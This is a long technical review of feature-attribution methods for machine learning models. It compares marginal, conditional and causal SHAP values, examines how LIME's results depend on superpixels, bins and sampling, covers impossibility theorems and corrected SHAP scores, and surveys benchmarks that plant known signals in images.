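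Their example with real data is a boosted-tree model of mortgage default with 28 features, including the average, highest and lowest balances of each customer's accounts. A marginal fill can combine one customer's average balance with another customer's highest balance, even if that highest balance is below the average. For one customer, a group of related features raised the predicted risk more than any other group according to the conditional estimates, but lowered it the most according to KernelSHAP. Nobody knows the correct attributions for this customer, but a bank would give opposite reasons depending on which method it used.

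In simulations with ten features by Aas and colleagues, KernelSHAP had a mean absolute error of 1.18, compared with 0.20 for the best conditional estimator. These results can't settle the dispute, because the simulations treated the conditional values as the true ones. Janzing and colleagues tested both kinds of values on linear models, but took the marginal value, wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]), as the correct answer. Each test shows how far apart the two quantities are, and which one has the lower error depends on which is defined as correct.

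Conditional values are also hard to estimate. The simplest method averages the predictions for all training rows that match the kept values. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this fails when each of the input's values appears in no other training row, as is common with precise measurements. Once any one feature is kept, only the input's own row matches, so the first feature added gets the whole difference between the input's prediction and the average prediction. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does.

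They showed this with a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of the ten available features. The conditional estimates gave non-zero attributions to the seven unused features, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten attributions identical. Counting similar rows as matches reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on how similar the rows have to be.

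Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice should depend on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant, for example, needs to know what drives the bank's model. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub and, for each applicant, replaced up to ten features with their averages in order of attribution. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was guaranteed because, in a linear model of the log odds, setting a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly its marginal attribution. The experiment illustrates what marginal values are good for, but it is weak evidence about more complicated models.

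A biologist may care more about the process behind the data than about a particular model. In one study, researchers took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to pick only one gene from a group of correlated genes. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional values also credit genes that the model left out. An alternative is to keep marginal values and train a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

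Conditional values can credit a feature that the model doesn't use, which can help or mislead an auditor. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, and the conditional values still credited body mass index because it correlates with waist circumference and other features in the model. They suggest that this could reveal when a model relies on substitutes for a sensitive feature that its developers excluded. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor could instead conclude that the model uses the sensitive feature itself. An auditor can't distinguish the two situations from conditional values alone, and also needs marginal values or a list of the model's inputs.

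### Causal versions

Correlation doesn't show which feature influences which. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) therefore fill in the removed features as if someone had intervened in the real world to set the kept features to their values. This changes only the features that causally depend on the kept ones.

When two features are equal, their attributions depend on why they are equal. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ has no effect on x₁, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0, as with marginal values. A hidden common cause gives the same result. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also makes x₁ equal to 1, and each feature gets 0.25. In this case x₂ gets credit for an indirect effect, since it influences the prediction only through x₁.

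Heskes and colleagues illustrate the benefit of causal values with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. They compare two days at 13 °C, which is warm for winter but cool for autumn. Marginal values explain both predictions identically, while causal values can credit the season for its effect on temperature. Janzing and colleagues would reply that the season has no effect on the model's output once the temperature is entered.

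Causal values require knowledge of how the features influence one another, although Heskes and colleagues' method needs only a partial ordering of the features. An expert may be able to provide one for a table of medical or financial data, but it is hard to see what the ordering would be for the pixels of a photograph.

Aas and colleagues suggest a simpler way to handle strongly correlated features, by adding up their attributions and reporting the sum for the group. For two equal features, the sum is 0.5 under both the marginal and the conditional function, so the two functions agree. They disagree again if features in different groups are correlated.

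### Dividing an image into parts

For image explanations, the segmentation algorithm groups pixels into superpixels. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) compared four such algorithms on a network that detects malaria in photographs of blood cells. They marked the visible sign of infection by hand in 100 images, 85 of which the network classified correctly. For these 85, they measured the overlap between the marked area and LIME's most important superpixel, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

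| Segmentation | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's default | 0.52 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 |

Tuning quickshift accounts for most of the improvement. Schallner and colleagues also tuned all the other algorithms, choosing settings that maximised this same overlap, so the scores are probably too high. A high overlap shows only that the explanation matches a person's judgement of where the infection is. If the network relied on something else in the image, an accurate explanation should score low. The researchers don't expect Compact-Watershed to be best everywhere, since its small, even regions suit small parasites better than large, irregular objects.

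*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* compares superpixels with boxes around blocks of text and with regular grids on scanned invoices, budgets and forms, where colour and texture reveal little about the layout. The researchers ran LIME repeatedly and measured how similar its rankings of the regions were. They also added regions back in order of importance and recorded the average class score, called the insertion score, for which higher is better.

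| Regions | Rank correlation between runs | Surrogate's R² | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Text boxes with a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The text boxes also showed that the network relied on a shortcut, the identification codes printed on the documents. Superpixels often obscured these codes by cutting them up or merging them with their surroundings.

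The researchers attribute the better results to regions that follow the document's structure, but the number of regions seems to matter at least as much. The 4 × 4 grid doesn't follow the text, yet it was the most consistent of all, and adding a fine grid to the text boxes made them much less consistent. With fewer regions, LIME has fewer coefficients to estimate from the same number of masks. However, a coarse grid gives less detail, because it can't separate a code from the text beside it.

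Users can also draw the regions themselves. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) developed *LIMEcraft* for images that automatic segmentation handles badly, such as images with partly hidden objects, noisy images and many medical scans. The user outlines an object, and the software divides the areas inside and outside the outline separately, so no superpixel crosses it. The outline reflects what the user expects to matter, but regions outside it still receive attributions, which can show that the network relies on the background.

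The tool also lets users change an outlined region without removing it. When the researchers changed the colour of a skin lesion, the network's prediction switched from a mole (55% probability) to a benign keratosis (99.8%). Masking the lesion could have shown that the region affected the prediction, but could not have isolated the effect of its colour.

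## What has been proved about SHAP and LIME

The uniqueness theorem determines how SHAP divides a total among features, but not what a user may conclude from the resulting numbers. Other theorems address that question for both SHAP and LIME. They describe what the two methods return once an analyst has chosen the features and replacement values.

### The limit of LIME's coefficients

LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same input give somewhat different coefficients. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) were the first to prove that these coefficients approach fixed values as the number of samples grows. Their proof covers a simplified version of LIME for tables, applied to a linear model. Each fixed value is proportional to the model's slope in the corresponding column, so LIME does detect which columns the model uses. But they also found that a badly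 chosen parameter could make LIME miss an important column.

Later papers cover the official software's default settings and any model whose output is bounded, which includes every classifier that outputs probabilities. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients approach a limit that depends on the classifier, the image, the superpixels, the fill and the bandwidth, but not on the random draw. Their proof requires an impractical number of masks, which includes the factor M⁷ · e^(4/ν²), where M is the number of superpixels and ν is the bandwidth. With 60 superpixels and the default bandwidth of 0.25, this factor is about 10⁴⁰. In their tests on simple models, however, 1,000 masks gave coefficients close to the predicted limits.

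The general expression for the limit is long, but it simplifies when the bandwidth is very large and all masks count equally:

βⱼ = 2 · (E[f | superpixel j kept] − E[f]).

Here βⱼ is the coefficient of superpixel j, and E is the average over random masks. Since half of the masks keep the superpixel, βⱼ is the average score with it minus the average score without it. For the three-word review, the coefficient is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 for "not" and 0.45 − 0.45 = 0 for "bad", as before with equal weights. With dozens of superpixels, the formula also approximates LIME's coefficients under its default settings fairly well, because nearly all masks then remove about half of the image and have similar weights.

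### A shape split between superpixels

Garreau and Mardaoui apply their result to a shape detector, a classifier that outputs 1 if every pixel of a given shape is bright enough and 0 otherwise. They assume that the image contains the shape and that LIME paints removed superpixels black. If the whole shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0. If the shape spans p superpixels, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1).

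The detector outputs 1 only when the mask keeps all p superpixels, which happens with probability 1/2^p. If the mask is known to keep a given one of them, the probability is 1/2^(p−1). LIME's coefficient for that superpixel is twice the difference between these probabilities, which is 2 × 1/2^p = 1/2^(p−1). SHAP would instead give each superpixel 1/p if the baseline is a black image.

| Superpixels containing part of the shape | LIME coefficient of each | Sum of LIME coefficients | SHAP value of each |
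|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

Garreau and Mardaoui find the result reassuring, since only the superpixels that contain part of the shape get any credit. But the credit shrinks quickly as the segmentation becomes finer. If the shape spans ten superpixels, only one mask in 1,024 keeps all of it, so a default run of 1,000 masks contains about one such mask, and sampling noise can easily hide the coefficient of 0.002. A superpixel's coefficient also doesn't depend on how much of the shape it contains, so if a single pixel of the shape crosses into a neighbouring superpixel, that neighbour gets the same coefficient as the superpixel with the rest of the shape.

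The detector is an extreme case of an interaction. A trained network usually also responds to parts of an object, so its score should fall more gradually than the detector's.

### LIME and integrated gradients

Linear models have no interactions, and their limit is simpler. If the classifier multiplies each pixel value xᵤ by a weight λᵤ and adds up the products, the coefficient of superpixel j is

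βⱼ = Σ λᵤ(xᵤ − bᵤ), with the sum running over the pixels u in superpixel j.

Here bᵤ is the value that the fill gives pixel u. The result depends on the fill but not on the bandwidth. The default mean-colour fill can hide what the model relies on, as with the sepia photographs. For example, if the model measures overall brightness, all λᵤ are equal. The differences between the pixels in each superpixel and their mean then cancel, so every superpixel gets zero.

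Garreau and Mardaoui used this formula to connect LIME with integrated gradients. They approximated a network by a linear model whose weights are the network's average gradients along the line between the original image and the completely filled one. Putting those weights into the formula gives, for each superpixel, the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels. If the approximation is good, LIME and integrated gradients should highlight the same regions.

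They tested this on 1,000 small CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 larger photographs. For each image, they compared each method's five highest-ranked superpixels and divided the number of superpixels on both lists by the number on at least one.

| Network | Images | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | photographs | 0.43 |
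| DenseNet121 | photographs | 0.42 |
| Inception | photographs | 0.35 |

Two random lists would overlap by about 0.05 on the photographs. An overlap of 0.35 means the methods typically share two or three superpixels out of five. The coefficients differed considerably even where the lists agreed. For the shallow network, an analyst could replace LIME's 1,000 network runs with 20 gradient computations and lose almost nothing. The agreement weakens in larger networks, where the score changes less evenly between the filled image and the original. There is therefore little reason to expect a close match in today's much larger models. The agreement also disappears for random forests, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

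### The number of bins in a table

For tables, LIME sorts each numerical column into bins, by default quartiles. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg derived the limit for the default software. With B bins per column and a large bandwidth, it is

βⱼ = B/(B − 1) · (E[f | column j in the input's bin] − E[f]).

This is the average score when the column's value is in the input's bin minus the average when it is in any other bin. The formula does not use the input's exact values, and the same is true at other bandwidths. Two people whose values fall in the same bin in every column therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different scores.

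The number of bins LIME uses can determine whether a column seems to matter. Suppose the values in a column are spread evenly between −10 and 10, a linear model multiplies them by λ, and the input's value is 1. With LIME's default of four bins, the bin averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The input is in the third bin, and the other three average about −0.8, so the coefficient is λ · (2.5 + 0.8) ≈ 3.3λ. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The input is in the middle bin, and the other four also average 0, so the coefficient is zero for any λ. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with a linear model of ten columns, where changing from four bins to five moved all ten coefficients close to zero, both in the formula and in 100 runs of the software.

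They object that a display setting should not erase features that the model uses. But the five-bin answer is more defensible than it seems, because the value 1 is close to the column's average and SHAP would give it an attribution of only λ. With four bins, LIME gives 3.3λ to a value just above the average and −3.3λ to a value just below it. Both settings distort the contribution, and a user who sees only one explanation cannot tell by how much.

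Some of the results for tables are favourable. A column that the model never uses gets exactly zero in the limit, whatever the model does with the other columns. This is because the weight of a sample is a product of one factor per column, so the factor for an unused column cancels out. The cosine kernel in the image settings can't be split up like this, which is why the unused word "film" got 0.01 in the three-word review. For tables, the limit explanation of a sum of models is also the sum of their explanations, and a small change to the model changes the explanation only slightly.

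However, the explanation can be less local than users expect. The kernel counts the columns whose values fall in a different bin from the input's, regardless of how far apart the values are. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a regression tree on a function of two columns that was flat except for one bump. For inputs far from the bump, LIME gave the first column a large coefficient if the input and the bump shared a bin in that column, even though small changes to the input did not change the output. They expect this to happen less often in tables with many columns, where such alignments are rarer. For a model trained on wine data, they also found a coefficient whose sign changed with the bandwidth.

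### Inferring a model's behaviour from attributions

These results start from a known model and derive the explanation. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied the reverse problem of using attributions to infer how a model behaves. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower her score, and a hospital may want to know whether a classifier responds to a watermark on X-rays. Both questions are about how the model's output changes when one feature changes and the others stay the same.

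The theorem covers attribution methods that satisfy completeness, which is another name for local accuracy, and linearity. A method satisfies linearity if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would have if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients have both properties, and so does SHAP with marginal values or a single baseline. The theorem does not directly apply to conditional SHAP values, which can violate linearity when features are correlated, or to LIME, which is not complete.

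Suppose a user wants to distinguish two possible behaviours of the model near the input, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls. She may use any rule that turns the attributions into an answer, including one that involves chance. Let a be the rule's lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour, and b its lowest probability over all models with the second. Then

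a + b ≤ 1.

No rule based on the attributions can guarantee more than this limit, and rules that ignore the explanation can reach it. For example, tossing a coin gives a = b = 1/2, and always answering "rising" gives a = 1 and b = 0.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must include some values of the feature outside the range the user is asking about, which is nearly always true. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary deep networks with ReLU units meet this second assumption because they are piecewise linear functions and can represent such combinations. Linear models do not meet it, and their SHAP attributions reveal how the output responds to each feature whose value differs from that feature's average.

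The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but have the same attributions. For example, suppose two loan models use only income. Both give the applicant a score of 0.8 and the baseline applicant 0.3, so income gets an attribution of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 in both. Near the applicant's income, the score rises with income in one model and falls in the other. Completeness allows this because it makes the attribution depend only on the two scores, not on the slope at the applicant's income. If the baseline consists of many people, one can adjust each model's scores at incomes far from the applicant's until the baseline average is 0.3. If there are more features, both models can ignore them, and completeness and linearity then require their attributions to be zero.

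Conversely, if the baseline applicant's score rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the attribution of income falls from 0.5 to 0.2, although nothing has changed near the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that raising a feature with a positive attribution may not raise the score, and that the model may still use a feature with zero attribution. They cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer-drug trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on survival.

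Asking about a smaller range around the input doesn't help SHAP, because SHAP, like integrated gradients, still depends on scores far from the input. The gradient at the input measures the local slope directly, so it can be used to answer the question when the range is small enough.

### How often the inference fails

A worst-case result does not show how often such models occur. Bilodeau and colleagues analyzed one average case, using the family f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n ≥ 2 and a is drawn from a normal distribution. For the input x = 1 and certain baselines, the attribution and the slope differ in sign in between 25% and 50% of these models. The family is artificial, but it shows that the failure can occur in models far simpler than a network.

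They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image collections (MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test inputs per network. To find the correct answers, they moved one feature at a time up and down by up to 10% of its range and recorded the score.

The recourse task was to decide whether raising the feature gave a higher average score than lowering it, and the researchers answered yes if the attribution exceeded a threshold. The spurious-feature task was to decide whether the score varied unusually strongly with the feature, and the rule used the attribution's absolute value. The researchers tried 40 thresholds and compared the rate of correct detections with the rate of false alarms.

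SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all of these tests. On tables, three local methods sometimes did much better: gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME. But they failed in many cases, and Bilodeau and colleagues know of no way to tell in advance when they will work. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. The researchers suspect that the networks used for tables were simpler, which would make local slopes more informative.

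The image results provide little evidence about explanations that use superpixels. The researchers asked about single pixels and tested only ten per image. Very small changes to one pixel sometimes left the networks' output unchanged. Their version of LIME added random noise to pixels instead of hiding superpixels. The results for tables are more relevant to typical use because the features were ordinary columns and the SHAP values came from KernelSHAP.

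Despite the theorem and the experiments, SHAP values still contain information, since they divide the difference from the baseline among the features. A particular training procedure might also produce only networks whose attributions agree with their local behaviour, but anyone who relies on this has to show it for the networks in question.

### Querying the model directly

The researchers used a simpler method than KernelSHAP to find the correct answers. They ran each network on 20 altered copies of the input per feature, whereas each KernelSHAP explanation used 500 masks and 100 background inputs. Changing the income on a loan form and running the model again can answer an applicant's question about income in the same way.

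Bilodeau and colleagues prove how well this works for the spurious-feature task. Suppose the score changes by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, and the user wants to detect any effect of at least ε within a distance δ of the input. If she tries n random values in this range, she never raises a false alarm, and the probability of detecting a real effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

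For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect the effect with about 92% probability. If the score can change ten times as fast, it takes 57 queries to raise the probability above 90%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for a probability above 90%.

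Direct queries require the user to know which feature to ask about. Attributions are often meant to help earlier, when a developer has hundreds of features and doesn't yet suspect any of them. The theorem doesn't rule out that use, because a ranking can be a helpful list of candidates without guaranteeing anything about each of them. A developer who finds a watermark high on the list can then change the watermark and see whether the prediction changes.

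### A decisive feature with no attribution

Another criticism comes from researchers who study explanations with formal logic. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) give an example of a model with two features, each 0 or 1. If feature 1 is 1, the model outputs 1 whatever feature 2 is. If feature 1 is 0, the model outputs −1/2 when feature 2 is 0 and 3/2 when feature 2 is 1. The input to explain is (1, 1), so the output is 1.

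Feature 1 alone guarantees this output. But if all four possible inputs are equally likely, SHAP attributes zero to feature 1 and 0.25 to feature 2.

| Features kept | Average output (used by SHAP) | Is the output certain to be 1? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | no |
| feature 1 | 1 | yes |
| feature 2 | 1.25 | no |
| both | 1 | yes |

Adding feature 1 first raises the average from 0.75 to 1, and adding it second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. The two changes cancel, as they did for "bad" in the film review, so feature 1 gets 0. Feature 2 contributes 0.5 when added first and nothing when added second, so it gets 0.25.

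The irrelevant feature's attribution can be arbitrarily large. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) write the outputs for feature 1 = 0 as 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, which gives the example above when α = 1/4. For every α, SHAP gives feature 1 an attribution of zero and feature 2 an attribution of α. With α = 100, feature 2 would get an attribution of 100, even though it cannot change the output of 1.

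Such cases also occur when the output varies continuously instead of jumping between a few fixed values. Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous model whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate. It has two features with values between 0 and 2, and the feature that determines the output again gets a score of zero while the other gets 0.5. They report similar examples for differentiable models. These examples show that smoothness does not prevent the problem, but they do not show how often it occurs in trained networks.

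Feature 1 gets a SHAP value of zero because SHAP averages over the four possible baselines, and the attributions to feature 1 cancel. With the baseline (0, 0), feature 1 gets 0.5 and feature 2 gets 1. With (0, 1), feature 1 gets −0.5 and feature 2 gets 0. The other two baselines give zero to both features. An analyst who looked at the attributions for each baseline separately would see that feature 1 has an effect. An interaction index would also show this, with 0.25 for feature 1, 0.5 for feature 2 and −0.5 for the pair.

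SHAP's defenders can reply that its attributions are correct because they are meant to divide the difference between this output and the average, 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, among the features, not to show which features guarantee the output. This defends the mathematics, but a user who reads zero as "unimportant" can still be misled. Létoffé and colleagues quote a more practical defence by He and Shaposhnik from 2025, who acknowledge SHAP's limitations but point to its record in published discoveries in science, engineering and business. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of studies that rely on SHAP. A published ranking of risk factors with no other support needs this reassessment, but a discovery that later experiments confirmed does not, because its support no longer depends on the attributions.

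### Corrected SHAP scores

These researchers propose an alternative that starts from abductive explanations. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is dropped. In the two-feature example, the only abductive explanation is {feature 1}. A feature that belongs to no abductive explanation is irrelevant.

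The corrected scores are Shapley values with a new value function:

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

In the example, v rises from 0 to 1 whenever feature 1 is added, so feature 1 gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0. The researchers prove that a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The value function also works for classes with no numerical order, since it depends only on whether the prediction stays the same.

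SHAP gives both "bad" and "film" zero in "not bad film", but the corrected scores separate them. Suppose that a score above 0.5 counts as positive and that the eight masked versions are the only possible inputs. Keeping "not" and "bad" guarantees a positive rating, and neither word does so alone, so each gets 0.5 and "film" gets zero. However, the corrected scores are never negative and add up to 1, so they cannot show whether a word raises or lowers the classifier's score, or by how much.

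The corrected scores also depend on what counts as the same prediction. Rescaled to probabilities, the two-feature example outputs 0.75 when feature 1 is 1, and otherwise 0 or 1, depending on feature 2. If a user wants to explain the exact probability of 0.75, only feature 1 matters. If she wants to explain why the probability is above 0.5, feature 2 = 1 is also sufficient by itself, because the output is then either 0.75 or 1. Each feature therefore gets a corrected score of 0.5. SHAP gives feature 1 a score of zero, which is misleading in both cases.

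Checking whether a set of features is sufficient means considering every possible input, which is impractical for a large network. Marques-Silva and colleagues' software, nuSHAP, instead treats a set as sufficient if no input in a sample contradicts it. It then estimates Shapley values by permutation sampling. They compared nuSHAP with the standard shap library on ten tabular datasets and MNIST, using the same samples for both. For some of these datasets, the table gives the average agreement between the two tools' feature rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top three features. The shap ranking orders features by the absolute size of their SHAP values.

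| Dataset | Model | Features | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| iris | decision tree | 4 | 0.84 |
| mux6 | decision tree | 6 | 0.69 |
| spambase | nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.42 |
| adult | logistic regression | 14 | 0.31 |
| coil2000 | boosted trees | 85 | 0.08 |
| MNIST | convolutional network | 784 | 0.00 |

Létoffé and colleagues summarise these results as "essentially no correlation", which fits the last two rows but not the first two. Marques-Silva and colleagues go further and treat the disagreement as SHAP's error, because they assume the corrected scores are right. The comparison can't show that SHAP is wrong, since SHAP and the corrected scores measure different things.

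The MNIST model is the only deep network in the comparison, and the researchers explained 20 of its predictions. Each explanation used about 2,900 sampled images, a tiny share of all possible images with 784 pixels. A set of pixels can easily be counted as sufficient because no sampled image contradicts it. The guarantee that irrelevant features get zero then holds for the sample, but the network may still respond to those pixels in images outside it.

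## Tests in which the right answer is known

To test an explanation against a known answer, researchers either write the classifier by hand or train it on data with a planted signal. For example, they can give a set of photographs random labels and then add a watermark to every photograph labelled "positive". Nothing else in the photographs predicts the label, so a network that correctly labels new photographs prepared the same way must be using the watermark, and an explanation should highlight the watermark.

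Judging explanations by eye is less reliable than testing them against a known answer, because people tend to accept the explanation that matches how they recognise the object themselves. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls this confirmation bias.

### The simulated users of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues included three tests of this kind in the paper that introduced LIME, using 2,000 reviews of books and 2,000 of DVDs. In the first, they trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review. LIME also listed ten words per review, and its lists contained on average over 90% of the words that the model used. A greedy method, which repeatedly removes the most influential word until the prediction changes, did much worse on the trees, where removing a single word often has no effect. These models are far simpler than deep networks, and a sparse logistic regression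 is close to the linear surrogate that LIME fits.

The second test was about trust in single predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues declared a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. A fixed rule simulated a user who had to reach the same verdict from the explanation alone. With LIME, the rule subtracted the coefficients of the untrustworthy words and checked whether the surrogate's prediction changed. The table gives the range of F1 scores across four types of classifier. F1 combines the share of trusted predictions that deserved trust with the share of trustworthy predictions that the user trusted, and a perfect score is 100.

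| Explanation | Book reviews | DVD reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 14.6–14.8 | 14.2–14.5 |
| Greedy removal | 45.0–53.7 | 46.6–58.1 |
| Parzen (gradient of a global approximation) | 84.0–94.3 | 81.7–94.2 |
| LIME | 94.5–96.7 | 91.8–96.6 |

The random and greedy methods were weak baselines. They provide no coefficients, so the simulated user rejected every prediction whose list contained an untrustworthy word, and a random list of ten words contains at least one about 94% of the time. Parzen is a fairer comparison, and it came close to LIME on random forests. The test also suits LIME because it defines trust by how the prediction changes when words are removed, which is what LIME's surrogate imitates.

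For the third test, the researchers planted ten artificial words. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it appeared in 10% of each. They looked for pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1% while their test accuracy differed by at least 5%. The simulated user marked every artificial word that appeared in the explanations and picked the forest with fewer predictions that depended on marked words. Over 800 runs, LIME led to the better forest more often than greedy removal did. Choosing the reviews with SP-LIME helped most when the user saw only a few reviews. However, a real user could not recognise every artificial word on sight, as the simulated user did. None of the three tests involved a deep network.

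### Shortcuts planted in photographs

One way to plant a shortcut in a deep network is to pair each class with a background. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) did this by placing birds on skies and dogs in bamboo forests, then compared the maps of LIME, KernelSHAP and other methods with a mask of the background. However, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same data and found that it could reach high accuracy from the background alone, the animal alone or both, so an explanation that highlights the dog may be correct.

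Zhou, Ribeiro and colleagues avoided the problem by assigning labels at random. They trained ResNet-34, a convolutional network, to separate pairs of similar bird species, and planted one of five signals in the positive images: a watermark, a blurred edge, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours or a stripe of pixel noise. Of 100 networks, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy on test images, whereas a network that did not use the signal would get about half right.

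The score is the share of the total absolute attribution that falls in the region where the signal can appear. A good map should score close to 100%, while a random map would score the share of the image that the region covers. The researchers used GradientSHAP with the whole test set as baselines for SHAP, and the official software with quickshift superpixels for LIME. GradientSHAP did best of the five methods. The regions covered 40% of the image on average and received 69% of its attribution, so its score was about halfway between those of a random map and a perfect one. No method, including LIME, came consistently close to 100%.

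This score puts methods that rate single pixels at a disadvantage because it adds up absolute values, so small positive and negative attributions outside the region count in full, even if they would cancel within a superpixel. But the scoring does not explain some of the failures. The methods often highlighted the watermark region less when the watermark was missing, although its absence was the network's only reason for a negative prediction. Zhou and colleagues point out that a mask can easily hide a watermark but can hardly create one, which is a particular problem for LIME.

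The methods also had trouble with faint signals. When the researchers varied the height of the watermark's letters from 7 to 15 pixels, GradientSHAP gave more attribution to the larger letters. The other methods showed no consistent trend, and none reliably revealed the less visible signals, which are the ones developers most need help finding. The researchers suspect that LIME's segmentation may ignore a faint signal when it divides the image into superpixels.

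In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, so the bird also carried some information. Suppose 80% of the labels still match the species. A network given only the bird can reach at most 80% accuracy, while one given the signal can reach 100%. The signal raises accuracy from 50% to 100% if it is added first, and from at most 80% to 100% if it is added after the bird. Its Shapley share is the average of these two gains, which is at least 35 of the 50 points to be divided, or 70%. This minimum falls as the labels become more reliable. GradientSHAP's attributions followed the expected decline for watermarks but not for the other four signals. The mismatch is not necessarily an error, because this calculation divides the network's accuracy over many images, while GradientSHAP divides its score for a single image.

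### Artificial birds

Researchers can control every part of a synthetic image. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses rendered images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Researchers can render the same bird without its beak, which avoids the grey patches that distort masked photographs. Half of the training images had parts removed at random, so the network was also trained on birds with missing parts.

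Hesse and colleagues tested LIME but not SHAP. Their completeness score, from 0 to 1, rises if an explanation highlights enough parts to identify the species, if the prediction stays the same when only those parts remain, and if the prediction changes when they are removed. The score falls if the explanation highlights parts that don't matter. The study doesn't compare LIME with a random map, but it does include integrated gradients and a simpler method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient.

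| Network | LIME | Integrated gradients | Pixel × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.54 |

On ResNet-50, the parts that LIME highlighted were enough to preserve the prediction in 94% of the images, and removing them changed it in 92%. LIME lost points mainly by highlighting parts that the network didn't need. All methods' scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the threshold for "highlighted" that gave the best balance.

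The same study lists zeros for LIME on two other measures, which concern the relative importance of the parts and the difference between explanations for different classes. Hesse and colleagues reduced LIME's output to a map of important and unimportant pixels, which discards the coefficients and leaves nothing to rank, so the zeros are not measurements. LIME's overall average of about 0.3 includes them, so it is not evidence that LIME did badly.

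### Hidden shapes and edge detectors

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) reports much worse results on a benchmark of 64 × 64 grey images that each contain a T-shape, an L-shape or both. In one task the shapes stay in place, in another they move and rotate, and in a third the class depends on whether the two shapes have the same or opposite brightness. The background is random noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Clark and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a small convolutional one, and explained only images that the networks classified correctly. They ran GradientSHAP, KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP, Shapley sampling and LIME with the default settings of the Captum software library. They then measured how much of the attribution fell on the shapes and how far the rest lay from them.

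They compared these maps with random numbers and with two edge detectors, which mark abrupt changes in brightness and have no access to the network. On smoothed noise, the Laplace filter, one of the edge detectors, beat nearly all attribution methods when the shapes moved and rotated and in the task with two shapes. DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and Shapley sampling scored similarly in most cases, and no method was best in every case.

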